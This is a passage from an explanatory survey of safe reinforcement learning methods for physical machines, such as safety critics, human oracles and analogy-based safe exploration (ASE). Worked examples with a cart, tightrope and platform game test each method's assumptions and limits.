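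During practice, SQRL trains a *safety critic*, a network that estimates how likely a state-action pair is to lead to failure. The critic uses the same kind of recursive update as Q-learning, with failures in place of rewards:

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ E[Q_safe(s′, a′)],

where I(s) is 1 if state s is a failure and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the policy's action in the next state s′. The estimate is therefore 1 once a failure has happened, and otherwise γ times the average estimate one step later.

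For the step-by-step cart with the buffer on its wall, let γ be 0.7, the researchers' default. Braking at (0, 2) causes a crash at the next step, so its estimate is 0.7. Braking at (2, 3) leads to (0, 2), so its estimate is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Accelerating at (5, 2) gets 0.7 × 0.49, or about 0.34, if the cart brakes afterwards. The critic finds the same chain as the backward algorithm, but learns it from crashes instead of a list of possible transitions.

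SQRL draws several candidate actions from the policy, discards those with an estimated risk above a threshold (0.1 by default) and picks from the rest. If none is left, it takes the candidate with the lowest estimated risk. In the experiments, these fallback actions typically steadied the robot but limited its reward for the rest of the run.

Discounting can make distant dangers count too little in the critic's estimate, just as it can in a cost limit. With γ = 0.7, an action that is certain to cause a failure seven steps later has an estimate of only about 0.08, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so the action is allowed. By the time the estimate rises above the threshold, it may be too late to prevent the failure. The cart avoids this problem because its longest chain takes three steps, but a robot that topples slowly might not. Srinivasan and colleagues choose both the threshold and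 the discount factor during practice, because testing different values on the target task would be unsafe.

The estimate also depends on what the controller does next. An untrained policy often follows a cautious action with a reckless one, so a critic trained on all the early data would rate even cautious actions as dangerous. SQRL therefore trains the critic on runs in which the critic already filters the actions. In the researchers' implementation, however, the action a′ in the update still comes from the unfiltered policy, because a new critic would reject most safe actions. During practice, SQRL favours actions just below the threshold, since their results show most clearly where the boundary lies.

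Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks. In one, a point had to reach a goal despite random disturbances, either over a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a long detour. In another, a four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second had to walk at 0.4. In the third, a five-fingered hand had to turn a cube further than it had practised, without dropping it.

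While learning the target task, the point had a fall rate of 1 per cent. The walking robot fell about 5 per cent of the time, and about three times as often when it used the same learning algorithm without a critic. The hand dropped the cube less often with the critic than with any other method, but it performed the task better without the critic. On the lava task, the point took the detour when the threshold was 0.05 and crossed the bridge when it was 0.2, as intended.

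These figures include failures during learning, which many studies leave out, but not failures during practice, which the researchers report only as curves. A five per cent failure rate is also high for a real robot. Learning the target task takes 500,000 steps and a run lasts at most 500, so there are at least 1,000 runs. If one in twenty ends in a fall, the robot falls at least 50 times.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted probability of failure stays below the threshold throughout learning on the target task. For the proof, but not for their experiments, they assume that the critic is exact, that the practice data cover every state and action the controller will meet later, and that a safe action always exists. They also assume that every transition into failure has either zero probability or a probability above the threshold. This last assumption excludes rare failures,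 such as those of the cart whose motor surges once in a hundred accelerations. With γ = 0.7, a surge that causes a crash at the next step adds only 0.007 to the estimate, so SQRL would allow the acceleration.

### Failures in the task itself

Other methods learn a task and its dangers at the same time. A difficulty for all of them is that the data contain clear examples of dangerous pairs but no clear examples of safe ones, because a pair that has caused no failure so far may still cause one later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (Zhang and Guo, 2022) avoids having to call any pair safe. It trains a classifier F to tell pairs from failed runs apart from pairs drawn from all runs, and converts the output into a probability:

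P(failure | s, a) = F / (1 − F).

Suppose a pair occurs 1,000 times in the data, 200 of them in runs that ended in a crash. The classifier trains on it 200 times as an example from failed runs and 1,000 times as one from all runs, so the best value of F is 200/1,200, or one sixth. The formula turns this into 0.2, the share of the pair's occurrences that were followed by a crash. If a crash always followed, F would be one half, so Zhang and Guo limit the classifier's output to 0.5.

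Failed runs also contain many harmless actions. If nine out of ten early runs crash, the formula rates the first acceleration from the starting line as 90 per cent risky, because every run begins with it. The published algorithm avoids this problem by storing only the last state-action pair before each failure as a dangerous example, but the classifier then gets no direct examples of actions that lead to failure only later.

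Zhang and Guo end a run when the predicted risk of the next pair exceeds 0.9, rather than using the prediction to mask actions. They also subtract a penalty proportional to the risk from every reward. To calculate how large the penalty must be, they assume that risk rises linearly until the failure. A run that starts with a risk of 0.1 and would fail after 100 steps then ends after 88. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for a risk of 1 must exceed about 15 times the gap between the highest and lowest reward per step.

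The straight line does not fit the cart, whose risk jumps to 1 as soon as it accelerates at five metres. Also, ending the run works only in a simulator, which can put the cart back at the start. A real cart would keep rolling towards the wall unless a fallback controller took over.

In tests on four simulated robots that had to move without falling, the method earned high returns with few failures. It performed about as well as a method that learns a model of the robot, and far better than two methods based on cost limits and penalties. On two of the robots, it failed more times than the model-based method before it performed well. Zhang and Guo write that a learner in an unknown environment will inevitably enter unsafe states at first, so their method reduces the damage during learning but cannot prevent it.

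*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for detecting failures that are still many steps away. It trains one policy for the task and another only to stay safe. The safety policy receives a reward of up to 1 per step, which is higher further from failure. A failure at step t carries a penalty of 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)), which grows with t to cancel the effect of discounting. With γ = 0.9, the penalty at step 20 is about 82, or 10 when discounted back to the start. This equals the upper limit on the total discounted reward for staying safe forever. In theory, a state from which failure is certain therefore has a negative value, however far off the failure is, and a recoverable state has a positive one. When an action's value is zero or less, the filter uses the safety policy's best action instead.

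Learned values are not exact, so the researchers had to raise the threshold by trial and error. In one simulation, a car's shortest route led through a round obstacle. The filter raised the share of safe runs from under 2 per cent to 100 per cent, but the average return fell from 46.4 to 7.1. The other methods that avoided all failures had even lower returns.

The researchers also tested the filter on a real silicone limb that had to stay within 30 degrees of vertical. They had trained the filter in a simulator whose predicted angles were off by about 15 degrees. The limb stayed within the limit, but only with a threshold of 90 instead of zero, which made the filter very conservative. All these results are for the finished filter. The learner entered the unsafe region during training, and the study does not report how often.

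Sue and colleagues also describe Recovery RL, a 2021 method by Thananjeyan and others that combines a safety critic, a task policy and a separate recovery policy that tries to bring the machine back from risky states. According to Zhang and Guo, Recovery RL pretrains on data collected beforehand, so records of old failures can replace some new failures.

Plant records may not include the most dangerous state-action pairs, because operators avoid actions that they know to be dangerous. A predictor has to estimate the risk of these missing pairs from similar ones, and an engineer can't assume that a pair is safe just because it has no recorded failures.

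*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for predicting risk when the controller cannot observe the full state. For example, a controller that doses insulin measures a patient's glucose but not the meal the patient is still digesting. The method summarises recent measurements and doses, then predicts, for each possible dose, how likely glucose is to leave the safe range soon. It excludes doses whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold and, if none remains, gives the dose with the lowest risk.

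The predicted risk also affects how the method rates the remaining doses. Several critics estimate the value of each dose, and its rating moves from the highest estimate towards the lowest as the risk increases. If the highest estimate is 10 and the lowest is 3, a dose with a risk of 0.2 is rated 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6. With a risk of 0.9, it would be rated 3.7, though the risk threshold might already exclude it.

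In tests on simulated patients, the method kept glucose in the target range 82.0 per cent of the time for adults and 71.6 per cent for adolescents, more than any method it was compared with. Some of the other methods caused less low blood sugar but more high blood sugar. Liu and colleagues measured this over the two weeks after a month of training, so the figures do not measure how often glucose left the range while the controller was learning. That would matter most to a real patient whose controller started untrained.

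### People who block actions or answer questions

A person can often see that an action is dangerous before it does damage. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2023) describes an earlier approach by Saunders and others in which a supervisor watches every action in real time and can block it. A classifier trained on the blocked actions then takes over the blocking.

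This takes a lot of attention. At one action per second, 100,000 actions take about 28 hours. If the learner tries 1,000 dangerous actions in that time and the supervisor misses 1 per cent, the machine executes ten of them. A fast machine may also leave the supervisor no time to react.

Accuracy can make a classifier look better than it is because dangerous actions are rare. If 1 per cent of actions are dangerous, a classifier that blocks nothing is right 99 per cent of the time. An engineer should therefore measure the share of dangerous actions that the classifier blocks. This share can fall when the policy reaches states that the supervisor never saw.

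In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues reduce the need for supervision by having the learner request it. They study irreversible states, from which the learner cannot get back to its starting region without help, for example because a robot arm has pushed an object off the table. Once a run reaches an irreversible state, all later states in that run are irreversible too. A person can therefore label a whole run by binary search, judging the middle state, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. A run of 10,000 steps takes about 14 answers instead of 10,000. The search also finds the step at which the run became irreversible, which identifies the state-action pair to label as unsafe.

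A classifier trained on these answers predicts whether the current state is irreversible, and the learner calls for help if it is. On difficult object-handling tasks, the method needed about 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. However, the learner calls for help only after it has entered the irreversible state. This works for an object on the floor, which a person can pick up, but not for a cart that has hit the wall.

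Bennett and colleagues want the learner to take no unsafe action at all, even during training. In their method, SABRE, the learner acts without supervision and asks questions between runs. An *oracle*, for example a human expert, answers whether a given action is safe in a given state. The learner can ask only about states it has already observed, but it need not have tried the action. SABRE starts with a set of candidate safety rules and a policy known to be safe, such as standing still. It then repeats these steps:

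1. Count a pair as safe only if every candidate rule that fits the answers so far allows it.
2. Using only safe pairs, train a policy to reach states where the candidate rules disagree.
3. Ask about the disputed actions in those states, and discard the rules that the answers contradict.

Once few disputes remain within reach, SABRE learns the actual task using only actions that it knows to be safe.

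Suppose an engineer knows that the cart can safely accelerate from speed 2 if it is far enough from the wall, but not how far that is. The oracle has answered "safe" for 20 metres and "unsafe" for 2 metres, so the distances in between are unknown. The cart coasts closer, then queries the oracle about 10 metres and 5 metres. If the answers are "safe" for 10 and "unsafe" for 5, all distances above 10 metres must also be safe and all those below 5 must also be unsafe, which leaves only 6 to 9 metres unknown.

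Yes-or-no answers give the learner less information than measurements would. If the oracle reported that the cart had four metres to spare at ten metres and two at eight, the learner could work out that the limit is six. If the oracle answered only "safe" for both distances, the learner would learn nothing about distances below eight. Bennett and colleagues still prefer yes-or-no answers because people find them more natural to give.

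SABRE provably never takes an unsafe action in training, provided that the true safety rule is among the candidates, the starting policy is safe and the oracle makes no mistakes. This guarantee holds with certainty, not just with high probability. Under further technical assumptions, SABRE also finds a nearly optimal safe policy with high probability. Reducing the permitted loss of return tenfold takes at least ten times as many runs, but the number of questions to the oracle grows only with the logarithm of that factor.

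The test environment was small and artificial, with four actions and runs of five steps. The learner could take a path with high rewards, where it learned about safety slowly, or one with low rewards, where it learned quickly. SABRE took no unsafe actions, and its final return was similar to that of an ordinary learner, which took many. It asked about only 0.2 per cent of the pairs it encountered. But it spent 5,500 of its 7,000 runs learning about safety while ignoring reward, which would be expensive on a real machine. A simpler method that pursued reward from the start and asked about disputed pairs as they came up also did very well, though it took longer to find a nearly optimal policy.

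The oracle also has to recognise delayed dangers. An expert who considers only the next step would allow the cart to accelerate when it is at five metres with speed two. No policy is safe after that, so SABRE's assumption of a safe starting policy fails as well.

### When the rule is wrong

SABRE's guarantee also fails if the candidate rules leave out something that affects safety. Suppose the rules depend only on distance and speed, but the load also affects braking. The oracle sees an empty cart at seven metres and truthfully answers that accelerating is safe. SABRE then treats accelerating at seven metres as safe for a fully loaded cart too, and never asks again. Bennett and colleagues call this dependence on a correct set of candidates a major limitation.

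Unsafe labels can also come from written rules. An engineer can use a *neuro-symbolic* method, which combines the rules with a neural network that recognises the situation. Another option is to describe the machine to a language model and have it write the mask that blocks unsafe actions. Neither approach requires the machine to be damaged first, but a plausible rule may still be wrong. In a neuro-symbolic system, even a correct rule gives the wrong label if the network misidentifies the situation.

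Suppose a language model writes the rule "do not accelerate closer than five metres from the wall". On the 20-metre track, this rule labels 20 pairs as unsafe. Fourteen of them are among the 30 dangerous pairs that the backward algorithm labels, and the other six are false alarms, such as accelerating from rest at two metres. The rule misses the remaining 16 dangerous pairs, more than half of the total, including accelerating at exactly five metres and speed two, and coasting at one metre and speed two.

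An engineer can compare such a rule with the records before using it. A rule that allows an action known to have caused damage is wrong, but one that would have prevented every recorded failure may still miss others. If the mask is only meant to speed up learning, the engineer can relax it gradually and let the learner correct it. Relaxing a safety mask, however, would let the machine execute the actions the mask is supposed to prevent.

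### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a shield with learned labels has completed 3,000 trials without a failure. If the trials are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This is about 5 per cent for p = 0.001 and less for higher values. The engineer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.001. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the trials do not prove it.

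At a failure rate of 0.001 per trial, the chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 trials is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

| Trials without failure | Highest failure rate at 95 per cent confidence | Chance of a failure in 1,000 more trials at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 per cent | almost 100 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.3 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 63 per cent |
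| 30,000 | 0.01 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 300,000 | 0.001 per cent | 1 per cent |

Sue and colleagues calculated each safety rate for the simulated car from 100 runs, so a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of 3 per cent.

The steps of a real machine are also rarely independent. If the cart makes 3,000 steps in one afternoon, they all share the same load, weather and brakes. Those steps give no evidence about whether the cart has a fault that appears only on cold mornings.

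An average failure rate over all pairs can also hide a high rate for a rare pair. If only 30 of the 3,000 trials include a particular pair, the record can show only that its failure rate is below about 10 per cent. A good shield makes this estimate harder to improve, because a machine that stays away from the boundary collects little data there. The engineer could test the doubtful pairs more often, but each test might cause the damage that the label should prevent.

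The way a threshold is chosen can make a safety critic look safer than it is. An engineer might choose the loosest threshold that would have blocked every recorded failure. The same records then cannot test the threshold, because the engineer chose it to fit them. Testing many thresholds has a similar effect. Suppose the engineer tries 20 thresholds, each with a true failure rate of 0.001, and tests each on 3,000 new trials. Each has a 5 per cent chance of showing no failures, so the chance that at least one shows none is 64 per cent. A threshold chosen in either way needs a further test on data that was not used to choose it.

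Finally, the record applies only to the policy that produced it. If the learner starts executing a missed hazard a hundred times as often, as on the ten-step route, the failure rate could rise from one in 100,000 steps to one in 1,000. At the old rate, the machine had a 97 per cent chance of completing 3,000 steps without a failure, so its clean record is no evidence about the new rate. An engineer would have to restart the count after each such change, and a controller that is still learning may change its policy long before it completes 3,000 steps.

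## Extending a known safe set during operation

A controller that forbids only the state-action pairs labelled unsafe after failures still allows other unsafe pairs until they cause damage. The opposite approach forbids every pair until there is evidence it is safe. The controller starts with a small set of safe pairs, acts only within that set, and adds more as it learns how the machine behaves. SABRE uses an oracle's answers as evidence for adding pairs. Without an oracle, the evidence has to come from the machine's own movements.

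### What the learner must know beforehand

A learner without prior knowledge cannot guarantee safety from its first step. Suppose two machines look identical, but the left button destroys one and the right button destroys the other. Either choice would be unsafe on one of the machines. Doing nothing is not always safe either, since a drone in flight would fall. Roderick and colleagues therefore give the learner an initial set of state-action pairs that are certain to be safe.

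Practice inside the known safe set can't show the learner how its machine behaves outside it, because two machines can behave identically inside the set and differently outside. The learner therefore also needs a *similarity assumption*, which links state-action pairs outside the set to pairs inside it. For example, an engineer might assume that a vehicle brakes equally well everywhere on the same kind of floor.

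### Practising on a low rope

Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), an algorithm by Roderick and colleagues, transfers experience from safe state-action pairs to similar pairs that might be dangerous. They illustrate the idea with Philippe Petit, who walked a tightrope between two skyscrapers in 1974. A tightrope walker would first practise on a similar rope a few feet above the ground, where a fall does no harm.

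The learner knows the rewards and the immediate dangers in advance, but not the transition probabilities. The same action may have different results each time. The learner's task is to find the delayed dangers.

The engineer supplies two functions. The *analogy function* α translates the result of one pair into the corresponding result of another. If a step forward on the practice rope leads to position 4, its counterpart is position 4 on the real rope. The *distance* Δ limits how much the probabilities of corresponding results can differ:

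Σ |P(s′ | s, a) − P(α(s′) | s̃, ã)| ≤ Δ, where the sum runs over all next states s′.

Suppose a step on the practice rope succeeds with probability 0.9 and ends in a fall with probability 0.1, while the same step on the real rope succeeds with probability 0.85 and ends in a fall with probability 0.15. The differences add up to 0.1, so Δ must be at least 0.1. If the two ropes behave identically, Δ can be zero. Δ doesn't depend on whether a fall does damage, so the learner can study falls where they are harmless.

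To judge whether an action is safe, ASE needs a list of every state that can follow it, but not their exact probabilities. Roderick and colleagues assume that every possible result has a probability of at least τ, and that τ is given to the learner. If the learner's estimated probabilities are off by less than τ in total, a result that never occurred in the data must be impossible, because leaving out a possible result would by itself be an error of at least τ. ASE sets a stricter limit, requiring a total error below τ/2. For a state-action pair that the learner has never tried, ASE takes the error margin of a similar pair that it has tried many times and adds Δ.

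The error margin after n trials of a pair is

√(2 [ln(2^|S| − 2) − ln δ] / n),

where |S| is the number of states and δ is the permitted probability that the true error is larger. With 20 states, τ = 0.1 and a δ of one in a million, the learner needs about 22,000 trials of a pair to bring the margin down to 0.05. This assumes a perfect analogy. If Δ is τ/4, only 0.025 remains for the learner's own error, which takes about 89,000 trials. These numbers are very cautious, because the formula bounds the errors in all the probabilities together. With only 132 trials, a result with a probability of 0.1 would already have less than a one-in-a-million chance of never occurring.

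### How a pair enters the safe set

ASE first collects candidates, which are the pairs without immediate danger whose possible results it knows. It then removes unsuitable ones:

1. Remove candidates that the learner cannot reach from the safe set.
2. Remove candidates from which no sequence of safe or candidate actions can lead back to the safe set.
3. Remove candidates that can lead to a state where no safe or candidate action is available.
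4. Repeat these steps until nothing changes, then add the remaining candidates to the safe set.

Step 3 keeps the set closed, much like the backward algorithm, but with learned transitions instead of a supplied model. Step 2 requires only that a return is possible, not that it happens on the first attempt. This is enough when combined with step 3, because if the walker sometimes fails to move back, it remains in a state with a safe action and can try again, so it eventually returns with probability one.

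Suppose the walker can take careful steps, which sometimes fail to move it but never cause a fall, and quick steps, which cause a fall one time in ten. So far it has practised only forward steps on the low rope. Step 3 removes the quick steps on the real rope, because a fall there is dangerous. Step 2 also removes the careful forward steps, because the walker doesn't yet know what happens when it walks backwards. Once it has practised careful backward steps on the low rope, ASE can add careful steps in both directions to the safe set at the same time.

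ASE requires a return path even for a walker who only wants to reach the other building. Roderick and colleagues justify this by distinguishing two kinds of safe island. A *true safe island* has no safe exit, so a learner following even the best safe policy would have to stay there. A *false safe island* has a safe exit that the learner has not yet verified. If nothing on the island is similar to the exit, the learner can never verify it from there and may stay forever, although better rewards are available elsewhere. Telling the two kinds apart in advance could require checking every possible way out, so ASE avoids both by establishing a return path before entering.

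For a machine that cannot reverse, such as the cart, an engineer could add a winch to pull it back to the start, as long as using the winch is a safe action.

### Three policies

ASE switches between three policies, depending on how much of its intended route it has verified. It plans this route using the most favourable transition probabilities consistent with its data, which directs exploration towards places that might bring a high reward.

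- The *goal policy* follows the intended route. It acts when every pair on the route is in the safe set and the learner is in a state on the route.
- The *explore policy* acts when some pair on the route is not yet in the safe set. It practises pairs inside the set that could help to verify the route.
- The *switch policy* acts when the whole route is safe but the learner is somewhere else, perhaps because it has just been practising. It takes the learner back to the route.

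Following the goal policy for as long as the next action is safe would be simpler, but the learner could then repeatedly walk to the edge of the safe set and step back without ever making progress. Kolter, Reeb and colleagues explain this problem in *Interacting with an Unsafe Physical Environment* (2021), a patent application for the method.

ASE also has to choose which state-action pairs the explore policy should practise. It starts at the edge of the safe set, with the pairs on the intended route that it has not yet verified. If their results are uncertain, ASE looks for similar pairs inside the set. Otherwise it examines the pairs that could come one step later, then two steps later, and so on, because any of them could be part of the way back. On the tightrope, this search would lead from the first forward step on the real rope to the backward step needed for the return, and then to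 backward steps on the practice rope.

If the search finds nothing to practise, ASE labels the unverified pairs at the edge as unsafe and plans a new route without them.

### What the theorem promises

Roderick and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, ASE never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs, and takes only a limited number of steps that are noticeably worse than those of the best policy that stays within returnable safe pairs. The number of these worse steps grows at most polynomially with quantities such as the number of states and actions, the required precision and 1/τ.

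The efficiency guarantee is less useful in practice. For a machine with the cart's 84 states and three actions, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 0.1 and a δ of 1 per cent, the bound is about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps, or roughly 70 million years at one step per second. That excludes the constant factors that the theorem leaves unspecified. Roderick and colleagues did not try to make the bound tight, and it doesn't account for the benefit of exploring only near the intended route. The bound guarantees that the learner won't get stuck forever, but engineers can't use it to estimate how long learning will take.

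Both guarantees also rely on strong assumptions. ASE executes the pairs in the initial safe set without checking them, so a mistake in that set can cause damage from the start. The set must let the learner travel between any two of its states, and it must be varied enough for the learner to practise everything it will need outside the set.

The minimum probability τ is harder to supply. For the cart whose motor surges once in a hundred accelerations, τ can be at most 0.01. The number of trials grows with 1/τ², so in the example with 20 states, lowering τ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises it from 22,000 to 2.2 million per pair. A larger τ requires fewer trials, but the learner may miss rare events. If τ is 0.1 and a cable snaps once in 100,000 uses, the learner has about an 80 per cent chance of completing its 22,000 trials without seeing the cable snap, and it would then conclude that the cable cannot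 snap.

The assumption about return paths is the most demanding. Whenever a safe pair lies at the edge of the current set, every unfamiliar pair on some safe way back must have a counterpart inside the set at a distance of at most τ/4. Any possible result has a probability of at least τ, so if only one of the two pairs could lead to it, their distance would be at least τ. The two pairs must therefore have the same possible results under the analogy, though the probabilities may differ slightly. For example, if gusts of wind can push the walker off the real rope but never reach the low practice rope, practising on the low rope cannot satisfy this assumption.

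Roderick and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that the best safe policy might use any part of the returnable region, so the learner must be able to verify all of it. Earlier methods did not need the assumption because they did not promise near-optimal rewards. An engineer who cares only about safety can also drop it, but the safe set may then stop growing.

### The grid world and the platform game

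Roderick and colleagues tested ASE on two small simulated tasks. One was a grid world in which the learner started on an island of seven by seven cells. Four smaller islands surrounded it, each separated from it by a line of dangerous cells, and one contained the goal. The learner could walk one cell or jump two, but 60 per cent of its moves landed one cell to the left or right of the target. A jump was therefore safe only if the cells on both sides of the landing point were safe too.

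At first, the learner could use only the central island, excluding its corners, and only actions certain to keep it there. An action counted as analogous in two cells if they were at most five steps apart. The far side of a neighbouring island was six steps from the central island, so the learner had to extend its safe set in stages.

The platform game had a longer delay between an unsafe action and its consequence. The player had to jump between three platforms, and its actions had no effect in the air, so a bad jump made a fall unavoidable several steps before it happened. Jumps from concrete were always at full speed, jumps from sand were always at low speed, and jumps from ice were equally likely to be either. Only a full-speed jump could reach the next platform. Two state-action pairs counted as analogous if they had the same action and the player was on the same surface in both, or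 in the air in both.

The researchers compared ASE with three existing methods that ignore safety while exploring: ε-greedy, R-Max and Model-Based Interval Estimation (MBIE). R-Max treats every insufficiently explored pair as highly rewarding, so it explores almost everything. MBIE provides the optimistic planning in ASE. All three methods could use the analogies to learn faster. The researchers also built safe versions of R-Max and ε-greedy, and a version of ASE that extended its safe set in every direction.

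| Method | Average unsafe states reached, grid world | Average unsafe states reached, platform game |
|---|---|---|
| ASE and the other safe versions | 0 | 0 |
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| R-Max | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy | 915 | 768 |

MBIE reached far fewer unsafe states than R-Max because it explored only places that might lead to the goal, but its 85 failures would still be far too many on a real machine. ASE reached no unsafe states and took far fewer suboptimal steps than the other safe methods before reaching a good policy. In the platform game, ASE explored mainly the concrete on the right side of the first platform, while the safe version of R-Max also explored the sand and ice.

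The efficiency comparison covers only five runs per method, but the differences were large. The absence of safety violations is weaker evidence about real machines, because the analogies in both tests were exactly right and the researchers did not test ASE with wrong ones.

### A patent application for physical machines

In a patent application that Bosch and Carnegie Mellon University filed in December 2019, Kolter and colleagues describe how ASE could control real equipment. Possible uses include vehicles, power tools, manufacturing machines, drones and heating systems.

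Its main example is a vehicle in a warehouse that has to fetch an item from a shelf. Moving towards the shelf is not immediately dangerous, but the vehicle may gain too much speed to stop before hitting it. It therefore practises the same movement elsewhere, on a floor with the same surface and slope but with nothing to hit. Once it has learned that it can brake in time, it adds the movement near the shelf to its safe set.

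The main claim covers a controller that keeps lists of safe and unsafe pairs, estimates the results of an untried pair from a similar one, and selects only actions on the safe list. Further claims cover raising an alert when a proposed action is not on the safe list, and extending that list only during training. Fixing the list after training prevents the machine from adding a dangerous pair to it later, but also from correcting a false alarm.

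The main claim allows a state-action pair to be added if the machine can return to the safe set with "sufficient probability", which Kolter and colleagues explain as an acceptable risk that depends on the application. The theorem is stricter and requires the return to be certain, given accurate estimates. A small risk on each trip may be reasonable for a vacuum cleaner, but it adds up over many trips, and the theorem does not cover it.

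Kolter and colleagues also recommend choosing τ below 1/(number of states × number of steps the machine will take), so that the machine is unlikely ever to experience a result that the learner has ignored. With 1,000 states and a million steps, τ would have to be below one in a billion. Under the error formula above, each pair would need about 6 × 10²¹ trials, so an engineer would have to give up either the recommendation or the formula.

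*Interacting with an Unsafe Physical Environment* (2021), the European Patent Office's public record of the application, lists matching applications in the United States and China. The search report marks three earlier documents with an X, meaning each could by itself count against a claim's novelty or inventiveness, and one of these is a 2013 US patent by Hans and others. The amended main claim adds that the controller records transition probabilities while the machine operates. These details are not evidence that Bosch or anyone else uses the method, and the application's worked examples are the same grid world and platform game.

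### Smoothness and small changes

Analogies can connect distant places, but someone has to specify them. SafeMDP, a 2016 method by Turchetta and others, instead assumes that safety changes smoothly from one state to the next. It uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts a quantity from nearby measurements and gives an error margin that grows with distance from them. (Engineers also use such models to plan measurements on engines.)

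Suppose a vehicle exploring hilly ground would tip over on slopes steeper than 25 degrees. The model predicts a slope of 18 degrees at one spot, with a margin of 5. The worst plausible value is 23, so the vehicle may go there if it can also get back. The model also predicts 18 degrees at a spot further away, but with a margin of 9. The worst plausible value there is 27, so the vehicle has to stay away until closer measurements reduce the margin.

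Roderick and colleagues point out two differences between SafeMDP and ASE. SafeMDP explores as much of the safe region as possible, whether or not this helps with a task. It also assumes that an action always has the same result in a given state. A Gaussian process can represent the learner's uncertainty about the ground, but this is different from randomness in the result, as when wheels slip on one attempt and grip on the next. SafeMDP suits mapping unfamiliar terrain with a reliable vehicle better than controlling a machine whose movements are partly random.

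In 2012, García and Fernández proposed PI-SRL, a simpler way to explore beyond familiar behaviour. It starts with a baseline controller that is safe but not very good, and adds small random changes to its actions. If a change improves the result, the learner adopts it. When the machine enters a state too different from the known ones, the baseline controller takes over. PI-SRL therefore needs no transition model, but it assumes that a small change to a safe action is also safe, or at least that the baseline can recover from it.

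That assumption is weakest near a limit. According to the braking formula, the continuously moving cart at 4 metres per second needs to be about 7.19 metres from the wall to accelerate safely at 1 metre per second squared, and about 7.31 metres to accelerate safely at 1.1. If the cart is 7.25 metres away, the baseline's acceleration is safe, but a 10 per cent stronger one makes a crash unavoidable. Smaller changes reduce this risk but slow learning, and no change is small enough to be safe exactly at the limit.

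### Staying inside the safe set

A learner can also improve without extending its safe set. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) collect all training data with a *behaviour policy* that is supposed to remain in safe states. This policy can come from hand-written rules, an existing controller or records of safe operation. It doesn't have to be good at the task, but it has to vary its actions enough for the learner to compare them.

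Ordinary Q-learning could overrate actions that are missing from the data. The method of Lim and colleagues therefore gives less weight to actions that the behaviour policy rarely chooses. After training, the probability of each action is proportional to

π_b(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / λ),

where π_b is the behaviour policy and λ controls how closely the new policy follows it. Suppose the step-by-step cart is at five metres and speed two, its behaviour policy coasts with probability 0.6 and brakes with probability 0.4, and the learned values are 2 for coasting and 1 for braking. With λ = 1, the new policy coasts about 80 per cent of the time.

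If π_b is exactly zero for accelerating, the new policy never accelerates. However, Lim and colleagues add a small probability to every action in this formula, because their calculation does not work with zeros. They note that this does not affect safety during training, when the original behaviour policy controls the machine. But it can affect the finished policy. Suppose the added probability is 0.01 per action, and accelerating still has its initial value of zero because the cart has never tried it. The finished policy then accelerates about 0.2 per cent of the time. If the cart loses points at each step, so that coasting is worth −3 and braking −4, accelerating has the highest value, and the cart accelerates about 21 per cent of the time. A mask on the finished policy would prevent this.

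On Frozen Lake, the method learned faster and more consistently than ordinary Q-learning with the same behaviour policy. It also did well on most versions of CartPole, a game in which a cart balances a pole. It was too cautious and earned low returns on the two versions with continuous actions and a behaviour policy learned from records. The standard versions of both games have no negative rewards, so they would not show the problem with untried actions.

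Lim and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, their behaviour policies may have a small probability of reaching unsafe states. If the behaviour policy is safe, the method needs no analogies or smoothness assumption, because it does not involve predicting whether untried actions are safe. However, it cannot find a better route outside the region that the behaviour policy visits. That limitation may be acceptable for a plant whose existing controller already covers the useful operating range.

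### When the similarity is false

Suppose frost covers the edge of the first platform in the game, but the engineer's analogy treats it as concrete. The learner has practised 1,000 jumps from concrete, all at full speed. From the frosted edge, half the jumps are too slow. The true distance between the two state-action pairs is |1 − 0.5| + |0 − 0.5| = 1, but the engineer has set it to zero. ASE therefore adds the jump from the frosted edge to the safe set, and the player has a 50 per cent chance of falling.

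More practice on concrete would only reduce the error margin of an estimate that does not apply to the frosted edge, so it would not reveal the mistake. The theorem is still correct, but it no longer covers this game because it assumes a valid distance.

ASE would also be slow to learn from the fall. To estimate the results of a pair, it adds each similar pair's distance to that pair's error margin and copies the estimate with the smallest total, rather than combining the data from all similar pairs. The 1,000 jumps from concrete, at a supposed distance of zero, give a smaller margin than one jump from the frosted edge. The player would have to jump more than 1,000 times from the frosted edge, and fall about 500 times, before ASE used the data from that spot.

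A programmer could fix this by adding a rule to stop using an analogy when a pair leads to a result that the copied estimate rules out. Such a result means that either the analogy is wrong or the result is rarer than τ. The rule would also remove from the safe set every pair whose safety depended on that analogy. This would limit the damage to one fall, which may still be too many for a real machine.

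The learner can easily find some false analogies before any damage occurs. The first platform has concrete, sand and ice, so the learner can compare jumps on these surfaces in the middle of the platform, where a slow jump is harmless. Such tests are worth doing, but they cannot reveal a condition that exists only outside the safe set, such as wind between two tall buildings.

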